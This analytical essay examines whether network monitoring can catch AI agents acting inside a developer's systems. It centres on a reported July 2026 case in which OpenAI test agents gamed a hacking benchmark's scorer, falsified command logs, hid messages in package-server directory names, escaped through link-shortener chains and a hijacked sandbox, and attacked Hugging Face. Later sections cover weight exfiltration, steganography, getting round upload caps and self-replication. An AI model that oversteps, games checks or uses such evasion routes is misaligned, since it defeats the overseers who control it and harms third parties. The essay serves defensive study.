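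A model could also run on the victim's machine, as with the prototype malware that Import AI described. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies relied on a cloud service, a powerful local server or another outside system for reasoning. It tests models small enough to embed in attack software. No commands would then pass over the victim's network or through a model provider. But the attacker would have to use a much smaller model and would still need a way to get stolen data out.

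### Testing the argument

The first premise of the argument about an AI inside its developer's network is that defenders catch intruders because they must contact an external controller. Past break-ins support this only for outside intruders who need continuing direction. One could object that an AI directs itself, so even this narrower claim doesn't apply to it.

An AI that doesn't know a network needs information about it as much as a human attacker does. Claude had to scan the espionage group's targets before it could choose an exploit, and it needed the result of each command to pick the next. When an AI directs itself, this exchange of commands and results moves to the link between the model and its tools. Malware can avoid the exchange by following a fixed plan, as LAMEHUG largely does, but then it can't respond to surprises.

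The second premise is that the contact crosses a boundary the defenders watch. In the espionage campaign, this was only partly true, even though the attackers were outsiders. The attack crossed the victims' boundaries, but the conversation in which Claude chose each step went only to Anthropic, so a victim's defenders would not have seen it even if they had monitored their whole internet connection.

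Inside an AI developer's network, the commands may never reach the internet, so a monitor at the network's outer edge would miss them. The developer can instead put a monitor between the sandboxes and the inference servers. All the legitimate agents' traffic passes that point too, far more than people could read, but the developer can use software to do most of the reading. The software may not be accurate enough, even though the traffic is visible.

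According to the third premise, an AI on its developer's own computers has no external controller. But whether an AI counts as inside depends on whose network is meant. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were outside intruders to Hugging Face, whose own monitoring gave the first signals, according to SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) notes that the agents' activity was also fully traceable through public records.

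Other cases involve more networks. TechRadar reports that models from Anthropic and Meta attacked outside companies during tests run by another firm, Irregular. The developer, the testing firm and the company under attack would each draw the line between inside and outside in a different place, so the third premise can be true only for the developer.

A developer could even put the boundary around the model itself and treat it as an outsider to the rest of the company. The inference traffic wouldn't look any more suspicious, but the developer could apply default-deny to the sandbox, so that an agent assigned to fix bugs couldn't open a connection to the payroll system without setting off an alarm.

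Another gap in the premise is that an AI's location doesn't determine who is directing it. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who injected malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox and obtained the credentials it held, including API keys for several model providers. The AI ran inside the vendor's system, but a person outside controlled what it did. The premise therefore holds only for an AI that acts without outside instructions, and only when viewed from the network it runs in.

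Even in that case, the detection surface doesn't necessarily disappear. A model that acts through tools has to generate inference traffic, and the developer can observe all of it. But timing and destination no longer distinguish harmful activity from normal work, so the developer has to rely on the content.

A copy that ran outside the logged system would not leave that readable record. If it ran on outside computers and directed something inside the developer's network, its commands would have to cross the network's boundary. It would then be an external controller, and the usual C2 detection methods would apply, with their usual weaknesses.

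A copy of the AI that runs on the developer's own computers but outside the developer's logging is harder to detect. It could act without leaving a readable record or sending commands across the network's outer boundary. The developer would have to notice the copying, the computing power it used or the effects of its actions. If the copy left the network and never contacted it again, the developer would have no further control traffic to find, though any organization the copy attacked might find some.

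## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The case is close to the situation in the argument because no person directed the agents and OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure. It tests the argument for both outsiders and insiders, since the agents were outsiders to Hugging Face but insiders at OpenAI, and some of them also attacked OpenAI's systems.

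### A hacking test with unsolvable tasks

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most its models could do. The agents' commands ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's network that fetched packages from outside.

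Many of the tasks are probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents with an impossible task and a large budget kept looking for other ways to pass.

OpenAI let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigate the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The investigators traced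 a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, which suggested that their data covered nearly all of the activity, so their counts are fairly reliable. Their findings about motives are less certain, because AI agents read most of the transcripts for them and made mistakes.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat. In its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company explains that the agents inferred it might host the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most joined the attack for a less direct reason, to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed that a second check of their transcripts would fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI had no such check, and an agent could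 have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

No person gave the agents orders, but some agents gave orders to others. One agent, whose name began with PHASEONE, sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while that agent was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

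The attack began on July 10, when an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its secrets. By the afternoon, agents could run commands on such servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the company recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, 7,677 of which took place on July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds.

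The agents' traffic took three main routes.

| Traffic | Route | Why it blended in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | Notes in Artifactory, inside OpenAI's network | Sandboxes contacted Artifactory to install software |
| Agent to internet | Through Artifactory, and later also through a hijacked sandbox at another company | Artifactory's job was to fetch things from the internet |
| Implant to agent | Through a public dataset on Hugging Face | The hijacked servers' job was to process datasets |

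### Notes in the names of directories

The message board began on May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and left their own. They didn't have to break into anything, because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for installing software.

OpenAI wiped the board on July 6, when it rebuilt the server after an outage. Two days later, agents began writing messages as directory names in one of Artifactory's caches, where they could still create directories. Any agent that listed the cache could read the messages. They started the names with "zz", probably because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

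To send a file, an agent encoded it as text and split it across hundreds or thousands of directory names. Over the five days to July 13, the agents averaged about nine messages a minute and two file fragments a second. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

None of this traffic had to cross OpenAI's outer boundary, and its timing and destination would have revealed little. The directory names could have revealed more, because a program that installs software rarely needs to create a directory whose name is a sentence. By the evening of July 9, the list of names at the top level of the board had grown to 14 megabytes.

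Beacons are usually hard to find because ordinary traffic far outnumbers them, but in this cache ordinary entries were a small minority. OpenAI copied the cache on July 20, when it held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a random sample of the rest that over 90% also came from attempts to cheat and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. An administrator who opened five random entries that day would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing only ordinary ones.

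OpenAI also had the inference traffic, which included the agents' commands and written reasoning. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But OpenAI's automated review of agents' reasoning had concentrated on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on research tests. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

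Agents tampered with part of this record. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had at some point made the log show one command while it ran another. The cases they found were small tests, and the preparations for them remained visible. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered output that Wijk and colleagues found in transcripts from OpenAI, unless OpenAI's monitors use a separate log.

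### Out through the package server

OpenAI's network blocked direct connections to the internet. On July 9, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly and was blocked. It then got out through Artifactory, the package server. The network allowed Artifactory to connect to the internet because it had to fetch packages from outside, and agents could exploit it to fetch other pages. Some had already used the server this way in May, and on July 8 agents again reached an outside site, a public bug tracker.

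At the edge of the network, this traffic would have appeared to come from Artifactory, but a monitor there could still have compared each destination with those a package server normally contacts. Default-deny would have worked better if OpenAI had applied it as strictly to Artifactory as to the sandboxes, allowing the server to reach only a short list of software sources.

Some of the destinations were very odd for a package server. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside reconstruction from September 2026, the agents could at first only load web pages, not send data to them. They got around this by chaining free online services. They used a link-shortening site to create almost a million short links, each leading to a fragment of code and the address of the next link. They then had a public screenshot service load the assembled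 page in its own browser, which ran the code. The service returned a picture of the page, from which the agents extracted the results.

*Swarm traces* reports decoding more than 80,000 programs from these chains, an average of about 12 links each. If the agents created the links evenly between July 8 and 13, they made about two a second. Even a tenth of that rate would be an obvious anomaly in traffic from a package server to a link shortener.

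On July 9, the agents found a more convenient way out. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running a hacking benchmark there and had left it accessible without a password. The agents took over the customer's sandbox, though not Modal's own platform. From there they could run scripts and send any kind of web request. Hugging Face had been rejecting some of their requests from OpenAI's servers as bot traffic, and going through the sandbox helped them get around such blocks.

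A command could start with the model on an inference server, pass through the agent's sandbox and Artifactory to the sandbox at Modal, and then reach Hugging Face. Hugging Face saw only the last relay, as with Volt Typhoon's chains of hijacked routers. On July 12, the agents used a stolen key to connect the Modal sandbox to Hugging Face's VPN, so some of their traffic then arrived through the VPN.

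### A command file every five seconds

Once the agents could run code on Hugging Face's servers, one of them built an implant, a short Python script for the dataset-processing machines that Hugging Face calls workers. OpenAI's report describes how the script worked.

1. When it started, it uploaded a file that identified the worker and contained details of its network and temporary credentials.
2. Every five seconds, it fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset.
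3. It ran any new commands and uploaded the output to the same dataset.
4. The agents read the output there and changed the command file.

The dataset was a dead drop, much like the Google spreadsheet that GRIDTIDE's human operators used.

OpenAI's report doesn't mention jitter, so the intervals were probably very regular. The agents ran code on 41 workers. If all 41 had run the script for a full day, at 17,280 requests each, they would have made about 708,000 requests.

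But the workers also had legitimate reasons to contact Hugging Face's dataset service. Suppose that a worker normally sends it ten requests a second at random times. The script adds one every five seconds, or about one request in 50. A detector that groups traffic by source and destination would put all these requests in one series, and the coefficient of variation would stay close to 1, the value for random traffic. The script might also have reused one open connection, which a connection log would record as a single long entry.

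A Fourier transform could in theory still find the rhythm. Over an hour, 720 evenly spaced requests would produce a spike about 14 times as strong as the average background from 36,000 random ones (720² ÷ 36,000). But the spike weakens if the time taken by each request and command adds to the five-second wait.

Grouping the traffic by program, as Elastic's method does, would be more reliable. Unlike most victims, Hugging Face hosted the dead drop itself, so its systems handled both the workers' requests and the file they asked for. It could have searched for any file that its production machines fetched every few seconds, or for workers that uploaded to a dataset they should only have been reading.

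It's also unclear whether this channel crossed a boundary that Hugging Face was watching. The agents read and wrote the dataset from outside, but the public routinely does the same on the platform. The workers' half of the exchange went from one part of Hugging Face to another. So the premise that control traffic crosses a watched boundary is doubtful even when the controller is outside the victim's network.

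The dataset was one of several channels. A threat-intelligence company reported in SC Media that it had examined two public Hugging Face repositories the agents had used as dead drops. It retrieved 510 of the 544 files it listed there, including four different C2 programs. The agents had uploaded the files between 17:01 UTC on July 11 and 01:38 on July 12. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at around 01:30, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. That probably explains why the uploads ended.

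In its first statement, Hugging Face called the control channels "self-migrating", so blocking a single repository would probably not have stopped the attack. Its later timeline places them on "ordinary public web services", in a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

### Stolen data that arrived as a download

The agents took four private code repositories, along with credentials and private datasets. They encrypted one 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. They copied a 731-megabyte file first to the sandbox at Modal and then through Artifactory into OpenAI's network.

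The 731-megabyte file was exfiltrated from Hugging Face, but a company that distributes large files would hardly notice that much extra outgoing data. OpenAI received the file, so a detector there that measured how much data each machine sent out would have missed it. The amount of data entering through Artifactory might not have looked strange either, since software packages can be large.

Swarm traces also reports that agents exfiltrated data through DNS requests. On July 12, agents mapped Hugging Face's database servers by sending DNS lookups through an encrypted web service, so Hugging Face's own DNS logs might not have contained them.

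### The alerts

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. The table lists them with the later ones that ended the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet | OpenAI's report mentions none |
| June 27 | An OpenAI security tool flagged a port sweep | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
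| July 4–5 | Artifactory stopped working, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert | Responders found a break-in, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 9 | OpenAI's network refused an agent's connection to the internet | OpenAI's report mentions no alert |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face's monitoring connected several signals | Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16 |
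| July 19 | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials | OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

A port sweep checks many machines for services that accept connections, and attackers use it to map a network. The June 27 alert led responders to discover that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other systems. But the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, and two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face.

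The July 4 outage exposed the intruders because they had overloaded a machine, which is also how the Morris worm was discovered. Responders found that agents had administrator rights on Artifactory and had installed programs there. They closed the holes they knew about and brought up a new server early on July 6. Agents got back onto the internet less than 47 hours later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

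OpenAI admitted that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The refused connection on July 9 could have been another useful signal. The test gave the agent no reason to connect directly to the internet, and the attempt came from the machine outside its sandbox, which it should never have controlled. The refusal came about a day before the first leak from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's report mentions the refusal but no alert. Alerting on every refusal might have been impractical, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and ordinary software often tries to connect to the internet for updates. The report doesn't give the number of refusals, so it's unclear how many false alarms this would have caused.

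Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company discovered the break-in through a system that uses a language model to sort through security data. Several signals together revealed the attack, but the company doesn't list them. It later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so an alert may have gone unanswered then.

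OpenAI's alert on July 19 concerned a separate attack on its own infrastructure. Agents running on another unreleased model had found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, which let them create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. As OpenAI points out, they didn't have to maintain an implant, so there was no beacon for a detector to find. The security tool instead flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with Artifactory.

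The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from the system where OpenAI stores passwords and keys, and took full control of a server.

### Whether anyone caught the control traffic

None of these accounts attributes the discovery to C2 detection. Hugging Face mentions the control channels when describing the attack, but not when explaining how it noticed the attack. The channels may have been among the signals its system combined. OpenAI's alerts came from a port sweep, an outage and identity-related requests.

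The threat-intelligence company in SC Media came closest, because its monitoring identified the two dead-drop repositories during the incident and automatically listed their contents. But the company doesn't say that anyone understood at the time what the repositories were, or that it warned Hugging Face before July 13.

Elastic later matched the stages of the attack to detection rules it already offered. This is useful for its customers, but it doesn't show that the rules would have distinguished the attack from Hugging Face's normal traffic.

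For Hugging Face, the attack fits the pattern of earlier break-ins, where intruders had an external controller but defenders often found them by means other than traffic to that controller. For OpenAI, the argument's conclusion that this way of detecting agents disappears doesn't hold, at least in this case. The agents had no external controller, but they produced a lot of outgoing traffic because they were looking for something outside.

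Evidence about the attackers' infrastructure did help identify them afterwards. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, it contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face credentials it had found among its agents' files. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and that OpenAI then realized the two companies were dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside storage account that the agents used.

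By then Hugging Face had cut off the attack on its own systems. On July 13 it revoked the agents' access and contacted Modal to have them removed from the relay. Some agents mistook the resulting errors for ordinary faults, and one decided to wait for the service to recover.

On July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It also initially blocked all outgoing connections from the sandboxes. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference for the research model. Stopping inference shuts down the attacker itself, provided no copy of the model is running elsewhere, whereas a person whose C2 server is taken down can set up another.

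### What strangers could see

Some of the agents' earlier traffic had reached people outside both companies. Willison writes that OpenAI's agents began leaving lists of links on a dormant wiki for German software developers in late May. A volunteer moderator noticed the lists on June 2 and deleted them as spam. In the week after June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits, more than one a minute. When pages began to disappear in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies whose names started with ZZZ.

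During the attack, the two dead-drop repositories were open to anyone. They contained working passwords and keys, including a temporary key to a cloud account that stayed valid for several hours after the agents posted it. Hugging Face sent every file in the repositories to VirusTotal for malware scanning, as it does with files on its platform. Researchers who subscribe to VirusTotal can still get the files.

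The link chains took longer to find. On September 11, the founders of the startup Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for other traces, they found a scan of about a dozen short links, which they decoded into a program for exploring Hugging Face's internal network. They collected millions of links from the same site and followed the chains. Hugging Face confirmed that the programs matched ones from its own investigation. It had known that the agents used link shorteners but had not known about these links, which had been public for more than two months.

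## What an AI inside a lab would still have to send out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were trying to get something that was on the internet. An AI with other aims might need nothing from outside the network, or it might have to move a terabyte of data out.

### Aims inside and outside the network

The table sorts eight possible aims by whether they need outside contact.

| Aim | Outside contact | What has to cross the lab's outer boundary |
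|---|---|---|
| Copy its own weights out | Needed | The weights, often hundreds of gigabytes or more |
| Buy computing power | Needed | Sign-up, payment and logins, then commands to the rented machines |
| Recruit helpers | Needed | Messages of a few kilobytes, and the replies |
| Fetch information | Needed | Small requests out, larger answers in |
| Attack other organizations | Needed | Commands out, results and stolen data in |
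| Sabotage research | Not needed | Nothing |
| Alter a successor's training | Not needed | Nothing |
| Use the lab's computers for its own purposes | Not needed | Nothing |

An agent that writes research code could put a subtle error into an experiment, and its edit would only have to reach the lab's own code repository. It could alter a successor's training by changing the training examples or the program that grades them.

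OpenAI describes an agent that influenced its training without any outgoing traffic, and perhaps without planning to. The agent was supposed to recreate a software library by sending test inputs to a hidden original and observing the outputs. Instead, it found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, used this to access the library, and copied it exactly. Training rewarded the copy, which reinforced the cheating.

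METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the misuse of a lab's own computers. METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust, and it expected robustness to increase substantially within months. (Companies could leave the exercise silently at any point before they approved the use of their information, which limits how much reassurance it gives.)

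An agent with an aim inside the lab can still end up contacting outside systems if it lacks a more direct method. In July, some of OpenAI's agents wanted to swap the programs they had to attack for versions they controlled. Everything they wanted to change was inside OpenAI, but they put the replacement in an account at an outside storage service, then tricked Artifactory, OpenAI's package server, into fetching it and saving it under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine then ran it. An agent with more access could have skipped the outside account, so the table gives the minimum traffic for each aim, not the likely amount.

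An AI might need very little traffic to contact people. One July agent found email credentials in the hijacked sandbox at Modal, the cloud company, and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. According to Wijk and colleagues, it first asked the other agents, and one of them vetoed the email as social engineering. The email would have been tiny and would have left from Modal's network, not OpenAI's.

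An AI can pursue aims inside the lab only as long as the lab keeps running it. To survive a shutdown like the one OpenAI ordered on July 25, it would need a copy of itself outside the lab.

### What copies of one model tell each other

A human leader gives orders partly because group members want different things and would otherwise make different choices. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to make similar choices in similar situations. A group of them may therefore need few orders.

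The July attack supports this. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Only 25 seemed to be acting on an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 wanted information about the test's scorer or access to it. (An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail.) The agents also understood very terse messages, such as the first one on the main message board, which contained little more than a task name, a bug number and a request for ideas. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could fill in the rest because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

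But a copy doesn't automatically know what another copy has found or done. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, then guessed the name of another agent's mailbox and tried to leave a message there, but the other agent hadn't made one. The agent that created the main board didn't know that other agents had set up a different board on the same server about five hours earlier.

Passwords, working exploits and lists of failed attempts all have to pass from one copy to another. When a new agent joined the board with the same task as the board's founder and a larger budget, it first asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent them as a compressed file split across several messages. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials had to post them before other agents could use them.

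Wijk and colleagues sorted most of the board's traffic from July 7 to 13 by type. Of about 70,000 messages, 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked questions or made requests, and 5% were mainly about coordination. Some orders probably ended up in the "requests" category, so 5% may be too low. The agents also needed rules, such as "hold" and "veto" messages, for shared resources, and some still overwrote each other's work.

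If one copy ran outside the lab, it would need current facts from inside, such as new passwords. A password can fit into a single DNS query, so measuring traffic volume wouldn't reveal the exchange.

### Moving a terabyte of weights

Self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights out of its developer's control, usually requires sending far more data. Besides the weights, a working copy needs suitable hardware, software to run it and the model's architecture (how its parts fit together). In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) notes that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

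Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. Its weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

- At 1 gigabit a second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours
- Under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day: 1,000 ÷ 1 = 1,000 days
- By DNS tunnelling, at 125 bytes a query: 8 billion queries, or about 25 years at ten a second

An AI could shorten these times by shrinking the weight file. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight would halve the file but usually make the model somewhat worse. Ordinary file compression would shrink it much less, because trained weights contain little repetition. The AI could also train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation), but that would be a different and probably weaker model.

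Smaller models are much easier to move. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used an open model with 122 billion parameters, which takes up about 119 gigabytes.

| Weights | At 1 gigabit a second | Cap of 10 GB a day | Cap of 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 500 GB (the same model at four bits) | 1.1 hours | 50 days | 500 days |
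| 119 GB | 16 minutes | 12 days | 119 days |

A cap has to cover the whole network, not each machine separately. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, each server would send 100 megabytes. The alarm in the earlier file-server example allowed an extra 500 megabytes a day, so none of these servers would set off a similar alarm.

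Rinberg and colleagues also point out that a leak lasting months or years may be worthless to a thief because the model will be out of date by the end. That applies to a competitor who wants to sell the model's services, but less to an AI trying to ensure that a copy of itself survives, since an outdated copy might be good enough.

### How low a cap can go

RAND considers the large size of frontier models an advantage for defenders because it makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. But a cap on traffic addresses only some kinds of theft. RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company that co-wrote RAND's study. Rinberg and colleagues say the levels range from protection against amateurs to protection against the top operations of the most capable state-level attackers.

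Anthropic introduced a cap on outbound bandwidth in May 2025 as part of the security measures for its Claude Opus 4 model. Its report on those measures lists "egress bandwidth controls" alongside a system that requires two people to authorize certain actions. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the cap was meant to stop anyone from stealing the complete weights. According to the company's announcement, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, the goal was to set limits so low that even an attacker who had compromised much of Anthropic's systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

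These measures may not have been designed with a capable AI in mind. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post, quotes a version of Anthropic's policy, since revised, that left sophisticated insiders out of scope. An AI agent with wide access to internal systems is more like one of those insiders than like an ordinary criminal hacker.

A company that sells access to its models can't limit all outgoing traffic to 1 gigabyte a day, because it has to send answers to customers. Rinberg and colleagues say that data centres often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out to do this. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that the answers could still be small enough in total for a useful cap. It starts from a scaling rule under which a model trains on about 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each parameter. It estimates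 that a lab's best model will generate at most 10 or 100 times as many tokens as it trained on, and perhaps far fewer, because beyond that point the lab would do better to spend more on training.

By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters would train on 20 trillion tokens. If it also generates 20 trillion tokens over its lifetime, the generated tokens would take up 40 terabytes at two bytes each, or 40 times as much as the weights.

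The post proposes compressing the answers with a weaker model whose loss the lab could accept. Copies of the weaker model run on both sides of the capped link. The inner side uses arithmetic coding, which uses few bits for tokens that the weaker model predicts with high probability. A token with predicted probability *p* takes about −log₂(*p*) bits, which is 10 bits for a probability of 0.1%, 1 bit for 50% and 0.014 bits for 99%. The outer side uses its copy to recover the text and sends it to the customer.

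At the post's optimistic figure of 0.1 bits per token, the 20 trillion tokens compress to 250 gigabytes. An attacker who controlled every outgoing bit over the model's lifetime still couldn't get out the 1 terabyte of weights, or even the 500-gigabyte version. But at 1 bit per token, the tokens take up 2.5 terabytes, so the weights would fit. The post gives the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply making physical theft the only way to get the weights, and a 60% chance of being a useful defence even without that guarantee.

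Those odds depend on how much text the model produces. The post was written when GPT-5 was still a future model, and agents that work for days may produce far more text than it assumed. Much of this text is reasoning and discarded drafts, which the post suggests keeping inside the data centre.

### The lab's own large transfers

Besides sending answers to customers, labs move large amounts of data when they copy models between data centres and make backups, and some publish models for anyone to download. If a lab sends a 1-terabyte model to 20 sites, one more copy adds only 5% to the traffic. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers are routine in this industry, which makes a stolen copy harder to notice.

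A lab can deal with this by separating the links. The inference servers would get a narrow link for compressed answers, while a fast link would connect only to listed data centres and require two people to approve each transfer. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests physically moving the finished weights from the training site to the inference site. An unexpected destination or a missing approval would then be a much better clue than the size of the transfer.

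The AI must also be unable to change the limits. On July 19, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers in the company's cloud. These services pass internet traffic to internal machines, and OpenAI says they potentially exposed some of its research infrastructure. An AI with such access could open a new route that the cap doesn't cover. The post therefore recommends several independent monitors on the cable, and a cable too slow to send the weights quickly even if the monitors fail.

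A network cap also doesn't stop a person from carrying the weights out on a drive, and an AI might recruit someone to do this with a few short messages. The strictest version in the post therefore has guards search and scan everyone who leaves the data centre.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Even with a cap on outgoing data, someone who controls an inference server could hide model weights in the answers it sends to customers. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A hacked server could instead pick tokens that encode a few bits of the weights while keeping the text natural. A simple filter would catch long strings of numbers but not data hidden in natural text, which is a form of steganography.

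Rinberg and colleagues defend against it by making the random choices repeatable, which requires the server to derive its random numbers from a known starting value, the seed. In one common method, the server adds a random amount to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. A separate verification server runs the finished answer through the same model with the same seed and checks whether each token is the one that should have been picked. Checking an answer takes less compute than writing it, because a model processes existing text about 3 to 10 times as fast as it generates new text.

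The two servers don't always produce the same output, since small differences in hardware and software can change a close result. The verifier has to tolerate some mismatches, and an attacker can hide data within that tolerance. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic. If the lab sent out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the attacker could hide less than 5 gigabytes in it, so a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days to leak instead of about one.

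The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1%, but a later passage gives 0.01%. In a million checks, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false alarms, while the second would mean about 100. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) follows up this work with statistics suited to continuous monitoring, where a defender rechecks the evidence as more arrives.

Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. This gap matters more for an AI attacker than for a human one. If an agent gained access to the weight files, read pieces of them into its prompt and wrote them out in code, the verifier would run the same model on the same prompt and get the same answer, so the check would pass. The lab would have to prevent the agent from reading the files, notice the strange prompts, or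 rely on the overall cap.

### Small secrets and substitute models

Caps work because weights are large, but some of a lab's other secrets are small. RAND notes that an engineer could carry a model's architecture out in their head. A later RAND report adds that algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient, can leak through conversations or a visible screen. A 1-megabyte description of a training method would fit into about 8,000 DNS queries, though the recipient would still need the data and computing power to train a model.

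An AI might also continue its work outside without its own weights. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, agents that were supposed to copy an open model to another machine realized they could download it there from Hugging Face instead. An agent running on a secret model couldn't do this, but it could send out its instructions, notes and tools, which might take a few megabytes, and have an open model take over. The open model would probably be less capable, but it could pursue the same goal.

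### Can models copy themselves?

Tests of self-replication mostly measure whether a model can copy a model when told to. Air and colleagues at the research organization Palisade gave agents a machine that held a model's weights and a target machine that ran a website with one security flaw. An agent had to find the flaw, obtain a login, copy the weights and the software to the target, and start a copy that answered questions.

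| Model giving the commands | Weights it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

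In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received one prompt on a machine in Canada and copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy hacked the next machine through a different flaw. The researchers stopped the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes.

This shows that models can carry out the full sequence, and Claude's rapid improvement suggests that newer models do it better. But the targets had no intrusion detection, and their websites contained login details that real websites rarely expose. The researchers also provided target machines that had suitable chips.

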